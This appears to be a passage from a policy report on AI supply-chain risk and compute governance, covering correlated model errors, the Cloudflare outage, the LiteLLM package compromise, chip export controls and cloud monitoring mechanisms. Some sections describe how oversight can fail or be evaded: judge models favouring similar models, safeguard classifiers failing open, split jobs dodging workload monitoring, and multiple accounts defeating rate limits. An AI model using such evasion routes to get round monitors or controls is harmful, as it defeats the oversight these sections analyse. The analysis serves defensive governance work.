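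Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants. If they all use the same ranking, the second firm to hire chooses from the remaining applicants with no new information, and every firm underrates the same people. Firms with separate, slightly less accurate evaluators correct some of one another's mistakes. Each firm may still prefer the shared algorithm, even though the firms as a group would hire better people without it.

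Buying from different developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed evenly among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

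The 60% doesn't transfer directly to safeguard classifiers, which usually choose only between blocking and allowing. For them, as for the payroll filter and the bank's check, it matters how often both miss the same attack. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. A company that buys a second filter should therefore test both on the same attacks.

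The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Switching models can be expensive even when a better alternative exists. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe how developers become locked in by building applications around one model's quirks. They argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare parts that let conventional supply chains isolate and correct failures. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how common such lock-in is. Separately, products can share flaws because their developers adapted the same base model.

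### One outage, two rival chatbots

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare kept many people from reaching ChatGPT or Claude, although neither product's models had failed. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but both relied on it.

Cloudflare traced the incident to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot detector. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a size limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed. Serious errors began around 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06.

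Someone who gave up on ChatGPT that morning and tried Claude could have seen the same error. The main weakness of fallback suppliers is that they can share a component with the supplier they are meant to replace. Suppose two model APIs are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared component, both will be down at once for at least 4.4 hours a year. A buyer can't calculate this overlap from the two uptime figures, so it has to ask each supplier what that supplier depends on.

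Fallbacks are still worth having, because many interruptions affect only one supplier. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, a customer that had already tested another developer's model could continue working. Omdia has observed that businesses increasingly require support for several models, partly for resilience. But the fallback needs the same safety tests as the main model. Otherwise an outage could move every user to a model with weaker refusals, and an attacker could wait for an outage to exploit them.

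*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a failure called silent degradation, in which a bank's credit model, for instance, keeps answering on time while its decisions get worse. This may happen because the bank's customers have changed or because the supplier has altered the model. Uptime monitors will still show the service as healthy, so the bank has to check the answers themselves, for example by regularly running a fixed set of cases with known outcomes. It also has to decide in advance how many errors should trigger a switch to the fallback.

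### A compromised package

Most AI products also contain free software packages that few of their users have heard of. One widely used package, LiteLLM, lets a program send requests to many companies' models through a single interface, so it often has access to the keys for a customer's accounts with those companies.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. One contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and model API keys. PyPI's administrators blocked the package within hours. FutureSearch, the company whose engineer noticed the attack, counted about 47,000 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes. The number of victims is uncertain, because automated systems account for many downloads and one organisation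 may download a package many times.

The attack also reached people who had never chosen LiteLLM. DSPy, a popular toolkit for building AI programs, installed LiteLLM automatically and accepted new versions of it. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Stolen keys weaken controls elsewhere in the chain, because a thief's requests appear under a legitimate customer's account.

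The usual defences would have helped to different degrees:

- **Signing.** A publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, and the installer checks that nobody has changed the file since. An ordinary signature is little help if the attacker has stolen the publisher's credentials. A stronger version also certifies which public source code produced the package. The malicious LiteLLM versions had no matching release in the project's public code, so an installer that demanded this proof would have rejected them.
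- **Component inventories.** A software bill of materials lists every component in a product, including those that other components bring in. It wouldn't have blocked the attack, but it would have let a company find out within minutes whether it had installed one of the two versions. For AI products the list should also include models and datasets. A model behind an API is harder to list, because its supplier may change it without changing its name.
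- **Scanning.** Automated tools search packages for known flaws and suspicious code. These tools need protection too. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the theft of their credentials to a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that they ran while building the package.
- **Fixed versions and delays.** A company can accept only versions it has already checked, or wait a few days before installing new ones. Either rule would have avoided the malicious versions, since they were available only briefly. The disadvantage is that urgent security fixes arrive late as well, unless someone makes an exception for them.

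Of these measures, fixed versions and a short delay look like the best value for most deployers, because they don't depend on recognising the malware. Inventories come next, since a deployer that doesn't know what it has installed can't respond to a warning.

### Supervising suppliers that everyone uses

A bank can prepare for its own supplier's failure, but it can't see how many other banks would fail at the same moment. As Shelby explains, the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 addresses this problem by letting the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published the rules in November 2024. A designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test them against severe disruptions and report major incidents. The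 EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, provides for similar oversight.

Banks must still identify their important services, set an "impact tolerance" (the maximum tolerable disruption) for each, and show that they can stay within it. Shelby argues that these rules already cover AI systems that support an important service, but that banks often assess such systems for fairness and accuracy without asking what would happen if the supplier disappeared. He also warns that a tolerance measured in hours of downtime will miss a model that keeps running but gives worse answers, and proposes adding limits on how wrong the answers may become.

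The UK regime best fits large cloud companies and model developers, though its powers over them begin only when the Treasury designates them. Because it exists to protect finance, a hospital that relies on the same model as a bank would benefit only incidentally. The regime is a poor fit for a project like LiteLLM, which may be in thousands of products but has a small team. Funding for maintainers and better checks at package registries would probably help more there than a legal duty to run resilience tests.

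### Reach and fragility

PyPI's response to the LiteLLM attack shows the advantage of controlling software at a central point. By blocking one package in one store, its administrators protected everyone who hadn't yet installed it. If a thousand separate sites had distributed LiteLLM, each would have had to act. TSMC's position gives governments a similar advantage in controlling advanced chips, but it also means that an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would affect most AI developers at once.

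The Cloudflare outage shows the danger of relying on a shared protective control, because the component that failed was one. On the newer traffic software, the oversized file stopped legitimate visitors from getting through. On the older software, sites stayed up, but the detector rated every visitor as a bot, so customers that blocked bots turned away real people. A safeguard classifier shared by thousands of applications could fail in either of these ways, or it could let everything through.

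The operator of a shared classifier has to decide in advance what happens when it stops working. Refusing all requests for an hour is probably better than letting them through unchecked if the model could help someone build a weapon, but not if the service relays emergency calls. In either case, the operator can limit the damage by sending each update to a small part of the network first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

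## What can controls on chips achieve?

Governments that want to limit who can build advanced AI have mostly started with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Chips are excludable, because a seller can refuse a buyer and two people can't both use a chip's full capacity at once. They are quantifiable, so a regulator can count them and add up their speeds. They are detectable in the quantities that advanced training needs, because thousands of chips fill a building and draw megawatts of power. And few firms can make them, as TSMC's 72.5% share of the foundry market suggests. Data and training methods mostly lack these properties. For example, anyone with a dataset can copy it for almost nothing.

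All four properties concern how much computing someone has. They don't reveal what the chips are computing.

### From buying chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS confirmed in new guidance in May 2026 that this requirement still applied (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

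Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews licence applications case by case for sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. (TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of computing power in US export rules.) One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers.

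These rules left a gap because a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as demand from China moved to data centres nearby. This is displacement at the chip layer, since the export control kept chips out of China but much of their computing power could still reach Chinese companies over the internet.

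The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule intended to close that gap. It took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms happened on 19 November 2026. Some accounts give earlier dates because BIS released the text before then. BIS's own announcement is dated 15 November, and most law firms say 16 November. Because it is an interim final rule, companies must already comply even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

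### Who needs a licence

The main requirement applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, knowing that they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of the chips involved. The data centre can be in any foreign country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

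An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to cross it. The National Law Review article includes the same calculation for other hardware.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
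| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would finish that training run in about five months. The threshold therefore still allows a company to train a model that was near the frontier two years ago.

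An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several connected sites. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that pool their resources and workloads, even if the links are only digital. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand. If the sites work as one pool, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If the sites are separate, each provides only 7.9 million. A company could presumably stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unrelated operators. That would be awkward for one large training run, in which the chips must exchange data constantly, but it would work well for separate experiments or for running a finished model.

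The requirement can also apply long after a sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too much capacity to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved, and the operator needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), there is no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. But the National Law Review article notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese company could still rent from one without triggering this rule.

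### Asking about customers' customers

A chip seller usually knows which data centre is buying, but not who will rent the chips. Under the rule, BIS therefore expects the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

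The checks may have to go further. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers a data centre whose customer is an unrestricted company training a model for a Chinese one. A server maker in Taiwan might sell servers to a data centre operator in Malaysia, which rents them to a software firm in Singapore, which trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The server maker would need to learn about the client through two companies that both have commercial reasons to keep their customers' identities confidential. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers a right to this information.

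The rule's weakest point in practice is that the seller depends on others for the identity of the final user, though it can verify the number of chips in a shipment. The presumption of knowledge at least makes it risky for the seller not to ask.

BIS also made an exception for recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. It applies only if the data centre provides the computing exclusively for that purpose and the exporter files a report with BIS. The same chips could also train a language model, so the exception depends on the operator's account of what its customer is doing.

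### Five more countries and two grace periods

Smuggling is a separate problem from renting, and BIS addresses it by restricting where chips can be sent. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments and their recipients monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

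A third set of changes covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves but have manufactured abroad. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that such a chip falls outside the controls. This also affects some companies the changes aren't aimed at. Holland & Knight notes that Israel-based designers of advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

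Shipments already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres already providing restricted companies with large amounts of computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale point out that BIS doesn't define "significant" computing power for these existing arrangements, although the term appears to mean the same 12 million TPP.

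### Is renting out a chip an export?

The legal dispute is over whether export law covers computing as a service. A customer who rents a server abroad receives only results, while the server stays where it is. BIS previously advised that its rules didn't cover this service because the provider wasn't sending the user any commodity, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud access. WilmerHale take that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

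BIS tries to get around this problem by regulating what happens to the hardware. The argument seems strongest for a new shipment, where BIS is restricting the end use of a physical export. It seems weaker for a data centre that has owned its chips for years and signs a new customer. WilmerHale note that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for current data centres would lift.

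The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now also maintains that this phrase always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing. It wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and the National Law Review article mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along.

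The two tests can produce different results. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company stays below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but fails the 50% test. One with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company passes the 50% test but exceeds the threshold. If a court rejected BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the first data centre would not need a licence, but the second would still need one under the new rule.

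### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification could help show whether a chip is still in the building named on the export form, which paperwork can't do. A trusted server nearby would send the chip a random message to sign with a secret cryptographic key stored on the chip. The signature would show which chip had answered, and the delay before the reply would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

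Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the signed answer within 6 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could add a delay to make a chip look farther away, but couldn't make a distant chip look closer without extracting its key and putting it in another device near the server.

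Location verification for chips is partly ready. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. This is useful to an honest data centre operator who wants to prove that its chips haven't moved, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. A compulsory mechanism would have to resist an owner who has physical possession of the chip and possibly a government's help. It would also need a rule for chips that stop responding, because they could be broken, disconnected for security reasons or smuggled.

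One of the more ambitious proposals is offline licensing, in which a chip would slow down or stop after a set amount of use unless it received a new digital licence. Another would limit how quickly a chip could exchange data with chips outside a fixed group, making it harder to assemble a large cluster from smuggled chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) found that many AI chips already had some of the security features needed, but that these would need strengthening to withstand determined attackers. A licensing mechanism would also attract attackers, because anyone who took it over could disable other people's chips.

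The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on exported advanced chips. It was still a bill in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed it. The association objected to requiring mechanisms that are untested and may be infeasible, and argued that rushing them could damage trust in American chips. The association represents companies that would bear the cost, but the concern about trust has some basis. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking. If Congress hasn't passed the bill when its term ends in January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

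Location verification would help detect smuggling but not remote access. A chip in Malaysia would correctly report that it was in Malaysia while a company in Shanghai used it.

### How well have the controls worked?

Smugglers avoid leaving records, so estimates of how much they move are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many H100s would be about 185 times the November rule's threshold. Prosecutions confirm that large-scale smuggling happens. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

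Chinese chips are a second way around the controls. Domestic makers supplied about two-fifths of China's AI chips in 2025, according to the IDC figures above. Market shares count chips regardless of speed, so this figure doesn't show that China has replaced what it lost. It also doesn't show that the controls caused the shift, since the Chinese government had promoted domestic chips for years before 2022. But losing access to the best foreign chips gives Chinese buyers a strong reason to accept worse domestic ones, and their purchases help pay for the next generation.

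Chinese developers have treated the controls as a serious obstacle. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's main problem was restrictions on advanced chips rather than money. He had reason to want the restrictions lifted, but DeepSeek also worked hard to get around the slower connections of its H800 chips.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Suppose export controls leave a developer with a tenth of the computing needed to train a certain model. Training an equivalent model would then require log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings, which take about 27 months at the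 central estimate and between 17 and 47 months over the whole range. Smuggled or domestic chips would shorten the wait.

The leading developers benefit from better algorithms too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford a given ability, from a performance effect, in which those with the most computing reach new abilities first. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead without keeping any particular ability out of reach for long. DeepSeek's efficient training is evidence that the controls can't deny an ability permanently, but DeepSeek might still have done better with more chips.

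There is little direct evidence of what would have happened without the controls. It is also too early to tell how much computing the November rule has kept from restricted companies, especially since existing data centres have until February to obtain licences.

### Training compute as a warning sign

Governments also use computing to decide which models need closer attention. A training-compute threshold is based on the total operations used to train a model, whereas the 12 million TPP threshold is based on how fast a group of chips can work. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced and which BIS has now formally withdrawn, also used a compute threshold to decide which models needed export controls, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US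 BIS)*.

Training the most common kind of language model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above. Training time links the two kinds of threshold. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations.

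The main advantage of a training compute threshold is that a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training begins, while tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model. The threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford anywhere near that much compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it for these reasons as an initial filter to identify models that need further scrutiny, but they don't think it should determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take.

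*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If the computing needed for a given model kept halving every 8 months, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the threshold. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and its total need not include all the computing that went into the larger one. A specialised biology model may be dangerous at a size that would be harmless in a general chatbot.

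Inference adds another difficulty, because a model can do better by working longer on a problem. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a server in 5% of attempts, and a program can check whether each attack works. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, with no additional training compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that on problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute let it outperform a model 14 times larger when both used the same total compute. The advantage mostly disappeared on the hardest problems, so training still matters.

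Regulators could respond by lowering thresholds over time, counting later training toward them, or adding tests of what a model can do when it has plenty of inference compute. The first two would keep the filter easy to apply but would catch more harmless models. Tests would be more accurate but would come later. Regulators could sensibly use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide what happens next.

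Inference compute makes training thresholds less effective, but it makes controls on chips more relevant. Someone who wants to run 10,000 agents at once needs a lot of chips, no matter who trained the model. The November rule covers computing used to run models as well as to train them.

### Capacity, use and delay

Chip controls can help determine who gets large amounts of computing power. They are much less effective at limiting how people use it, because chip sellers can't see what their customers compute. They wouldn't affect the payroll thief, who needs only a laptop or a few minutes on a rented server.

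Chip controls are therefore useful against activities that need a lot of computing and actors whom a government can identify in advance, such as a foreign military laboratory training its own model. Even then, the controls are blunt, because a Chinese hospital group that wanted 800 H100s to develop a cancer model would need the same licence as a weapons developer. BIS can consider the difference when it reviews an application, but it has to rely on what the applicant tells it and what others can verify. Cloud companies and inference hosts can better see what their customers do once the chips are running.

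The usual reply to evidence of smuggling and substitution is that a control can be worthwhile even if it only delays rivals. If they gain an ability 27 months later, defenders have 27 more months to prepare. For instance, a developer could use a model that finds software flaws to help hospitals and banks repair their systems before attackers have a comparable model. Delay also gives governments time to test models and negotiate.

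This is a good argument, but it depends on how people use the extra time and on the drawbacks of the controls. The controls reduce sales that help fund American chip research, and they give China more reason to build an independent industry that US export rules can't restrict. They also delay only actors who lack chips, so a leading developer could still have an accident just as soon. A government that relies on delay should therefore be able to say what preparations it is making, such as which systems it will repair first, and check whether it is likely to finish them before the other side catches up.

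## What can cloud companies and inference hosts see and enforce?

A company that runs chips for customers knows who pays, can switch the machines off, and in some cases receives every request. How much it knows depends on the service it sells.

Some cloud companies rent out bare machines on which customers install their own software. The cloud company can see the paying account, the number of chips, their hours of use and power draw, and the volume of network traffic, but it doesn't normally look at the customer's code or data. If the payroll thief rents one chip for an hour to run an open-weight model, his bill looks the same as a student's.

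A host may also run a model that the customer supplies. The host then has a copy of the weights and can check whether they match a known model. Requests pass through its systems, but it may have promised the customer not to read them.

Other hosts choose which models to run and sell the models' outputs. They process the text of each request, so they can refuse one request without cutting off the customer who sent it.

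### Four jobs for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, is mainly about bare capacity. It leaves out services that sell access to a ready-made model, and it concentrates on the few customers who use enough computing to build or run the most advanced systems. It proposes four roles for compute providers:

- **Securer.** The provider protects its customers' models from theft, for example by limiting which employees can reach the machines that hold the weights. The paper judges that good current practice stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state's hackers.
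- **Record keeper.** The provider keeps a record of who rented which chips and for how long. After an accident, investigators could use it to find out who had trained the model. The provider would usually hold the records itself and release them only when the law required it.
- **Verifier.** The provider checks what a customer claims. A developer might say that it is training several small models, when it is really training one that is large enough to need reporting to the government.
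- **Enforcer.** The provider refuses to supply chips for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Banks and airlines already do similar work. An airline checks passengers' identities, keeps records and turns some passengers away. The paper points out that far fewer companies can host advanced AI training than can run a bank, so a regulator would have fewer intermediaries to supervise.

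It also keeps verifying separate from enforcing. A provider that finds a false declaration might only report it and leave the penalty to a regulator. A provider might also suspend a customer based on information from the police, without finding anything itself.

### Identifying a job without looking inside it

The verifier's role depends on what a provider can learn without opening its customers' files. The table summarises the paper's findings, which come from providers' privacy policies, other public information and interviews.

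| What the provider can collect | What it helps to establish | How a customer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | By faking much of it |
| Chips requested and hours used | Size and likely type of job | Very hard or impossible |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Size and type of job | By changing the job, probably making it slower |
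| How busy each chip and its memory are | Size and type of job | By changing the job, probably making it slower |
| Code, data and settings | Exactly what ran | No need: providers normally can't inspect these |

The billing records are the hardest to falsify, and they set an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have done. If a customer rents 500 H100s for 60 days, the chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at their peak 8-bit speed. The provider can tell from the billing records alone that the customer can't have used these chips to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A customer with 5,000 H100s could have reached 5 × 10²⁵, so the provider would have a reason to ask what the chips were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this method compute accounting.

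The provider can then look at the pattern of activity. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay almost constantly busy and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet, while a service that answers customers' requests must constantly communicate with the outside. The paper cites a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. It warns that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if alerts lead to government reports.

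A classifier's 5% error rate matters much less if the provider first uses billing records to rule out customers with too few chips for a large training run. Suppose 20 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared large training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. If it checks all 10,000, it finds 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 499 others. If the billing records first narrow the pool to 100 jobs, including the 20, it wrongly flags only 4.

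A determined customer could split a job among several providers, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Each provider would then see only part of the total. The paper recommends that providers report in a standard form so that a regulator can calculate the total.

Workload monitoring shows the size and type of a job but not its purpose. A thousand chips running a customer-service bot may look much like a thousand chips running agents that search for ways into company servers. It therefore suits a rule such as "report any training run above 10²⁵ operations" much better than a rule against helping thieves.

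### What happened to cloud KYC

Customers can fake their names and addresses more easily than the number of chip-hours they use. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts. According to a BIS summary, the duty would also extend to the companies' foreign resellers, and the government could restrict access for people who used the services for hacking.

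Cloud companies would also have had to report some AI training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would have applied when a provider knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large model useful for malicious hacking. "Knowledge" would have included awareness of a high probability, so a company couldn't have avoided reporting by deliberately not looking.

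The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump issued at the end of his first term, and the reporting duty came from Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that the second Trump administration repealed the Biden order. The repeal undercut the reporting duty but didn't by itself remove the basis for identity checks. Even so, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which relies on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised.

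The customer checks in the November 2026 chip rule are no substitute for the 2024 proposal, because they concern data centres outside the United States. But the proposal had a gap, since it covered only foreign customers. A domestic group could train a dangerous model without any check, and a foreign group could try to avoid the check by having an American open the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended also checking domestic customers who use computing power on the scale needed for the most advanced models. Few customers are that large, so a provider could investigate who really owns each one, as banks do for high-risk clients.

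The i2Coalition, a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, including web hosts and data centres, responded to the proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). If hosts had to check everyone, a company that rents out a few servers at a time would have to verify thousands of customers who couldn't train an advanced model on its machines. A threshold based on computing capacity would exempt most of those customers, but it would also exempt the payroll thief.

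### Twenty controls on running models

Hosts that run models themselves have more options. In his September 2026 review, Ansari divided twenty mechanisms into six for monitoring what happens, seven for verifying that reports are true and seven for enforcing limits. He rated each one's readiness from 1 to 4.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
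| 2. Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up | 2 |
| 3. Requires research | Important parts are missing; perhaps five to ten years away | 2 |
| 4. Speculative | An academic idea that nobody has put into production | 1 |

A rating of 1 doesn't require much. Isolated environments for agents' tools received a 1, although OpenAI was the only one of the four providers reviewed that supplied such an environment itself. The others mostly gave customers guidance on building their own. Reporting safety test results also received a 1, although no provider offers proof that the results are genuine.

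Ansari made all the ratings himself, and a second rater checked seven of them. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. One measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and a stricter version was 0.53. Neither figure is very informative with only seven items. The ratings are best read as one researcher's careful survey of product documentation.

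One example from each group shows what the mechanisms can do.

Hosts can monitor usage by counting tokens. For each request, the host's software counts the tokens in the prompt, the answer and any reasoning the model does before answering, then adds them to the customer's bill. All four providers already keep these counts, and a regulator could ask for the totals without reading any text. If an account's usage jumps from 10,000 tokens a day to 50 million, the host can see the change but can't tell from the count whether the customer is translating a library of books or attacking a bank's computer systems.

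A host could prove which model it ran by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with a secret key. An outsider then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model. If the host had substituted a version without refusals, the two wouldn't match. Ansari rates this as near-term. Google and Nvidia offer the underlying technology, but none of the four providers includes it in its model API. The proof also wouldn't show what users were asking the model to do.

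**Enforcing rate limits.** In the documentation Ansari reviewed, Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those in its highest standard tier 4,000. Sending 100,000 requests would take about 33 hours at the lower limit and 25 minutes at the higher one. Opening 40 accounts in the lowest tier would cut the 33 hours to 50 minutes. The effectiveness of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the host can recognise accounts that belong to the same customer.

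Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different users. He rated 13 as adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a user with moderate resources and 3 against a state. He rated none as adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers, though three offer partial protection: rate limits, trusted execution environments and cryptographic signatures on a model's reasoning and tool calls.

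This result is unsurprising, because a state that owns the servers can switch off the filters and falsify the logs. Even the partial rating for rate limits seems too high. Ansari bases it on the state still needing a commercial platform to operate at large scale, but a state with enough data centres of its own wouldn't need one. He concludes that export controls, controls built into hardware and international agreements have to cover this case.

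### When the developer is the user

Most of the mechanisms also have little bearing on the companies that build the models. In Ansari's analysis, 45 of the 60 ratings for a developer acting as the adversary are "not applicable", because he treats the developer's work as coming before deployment. But developers also run their own models, often before anyone else can, and sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers have.

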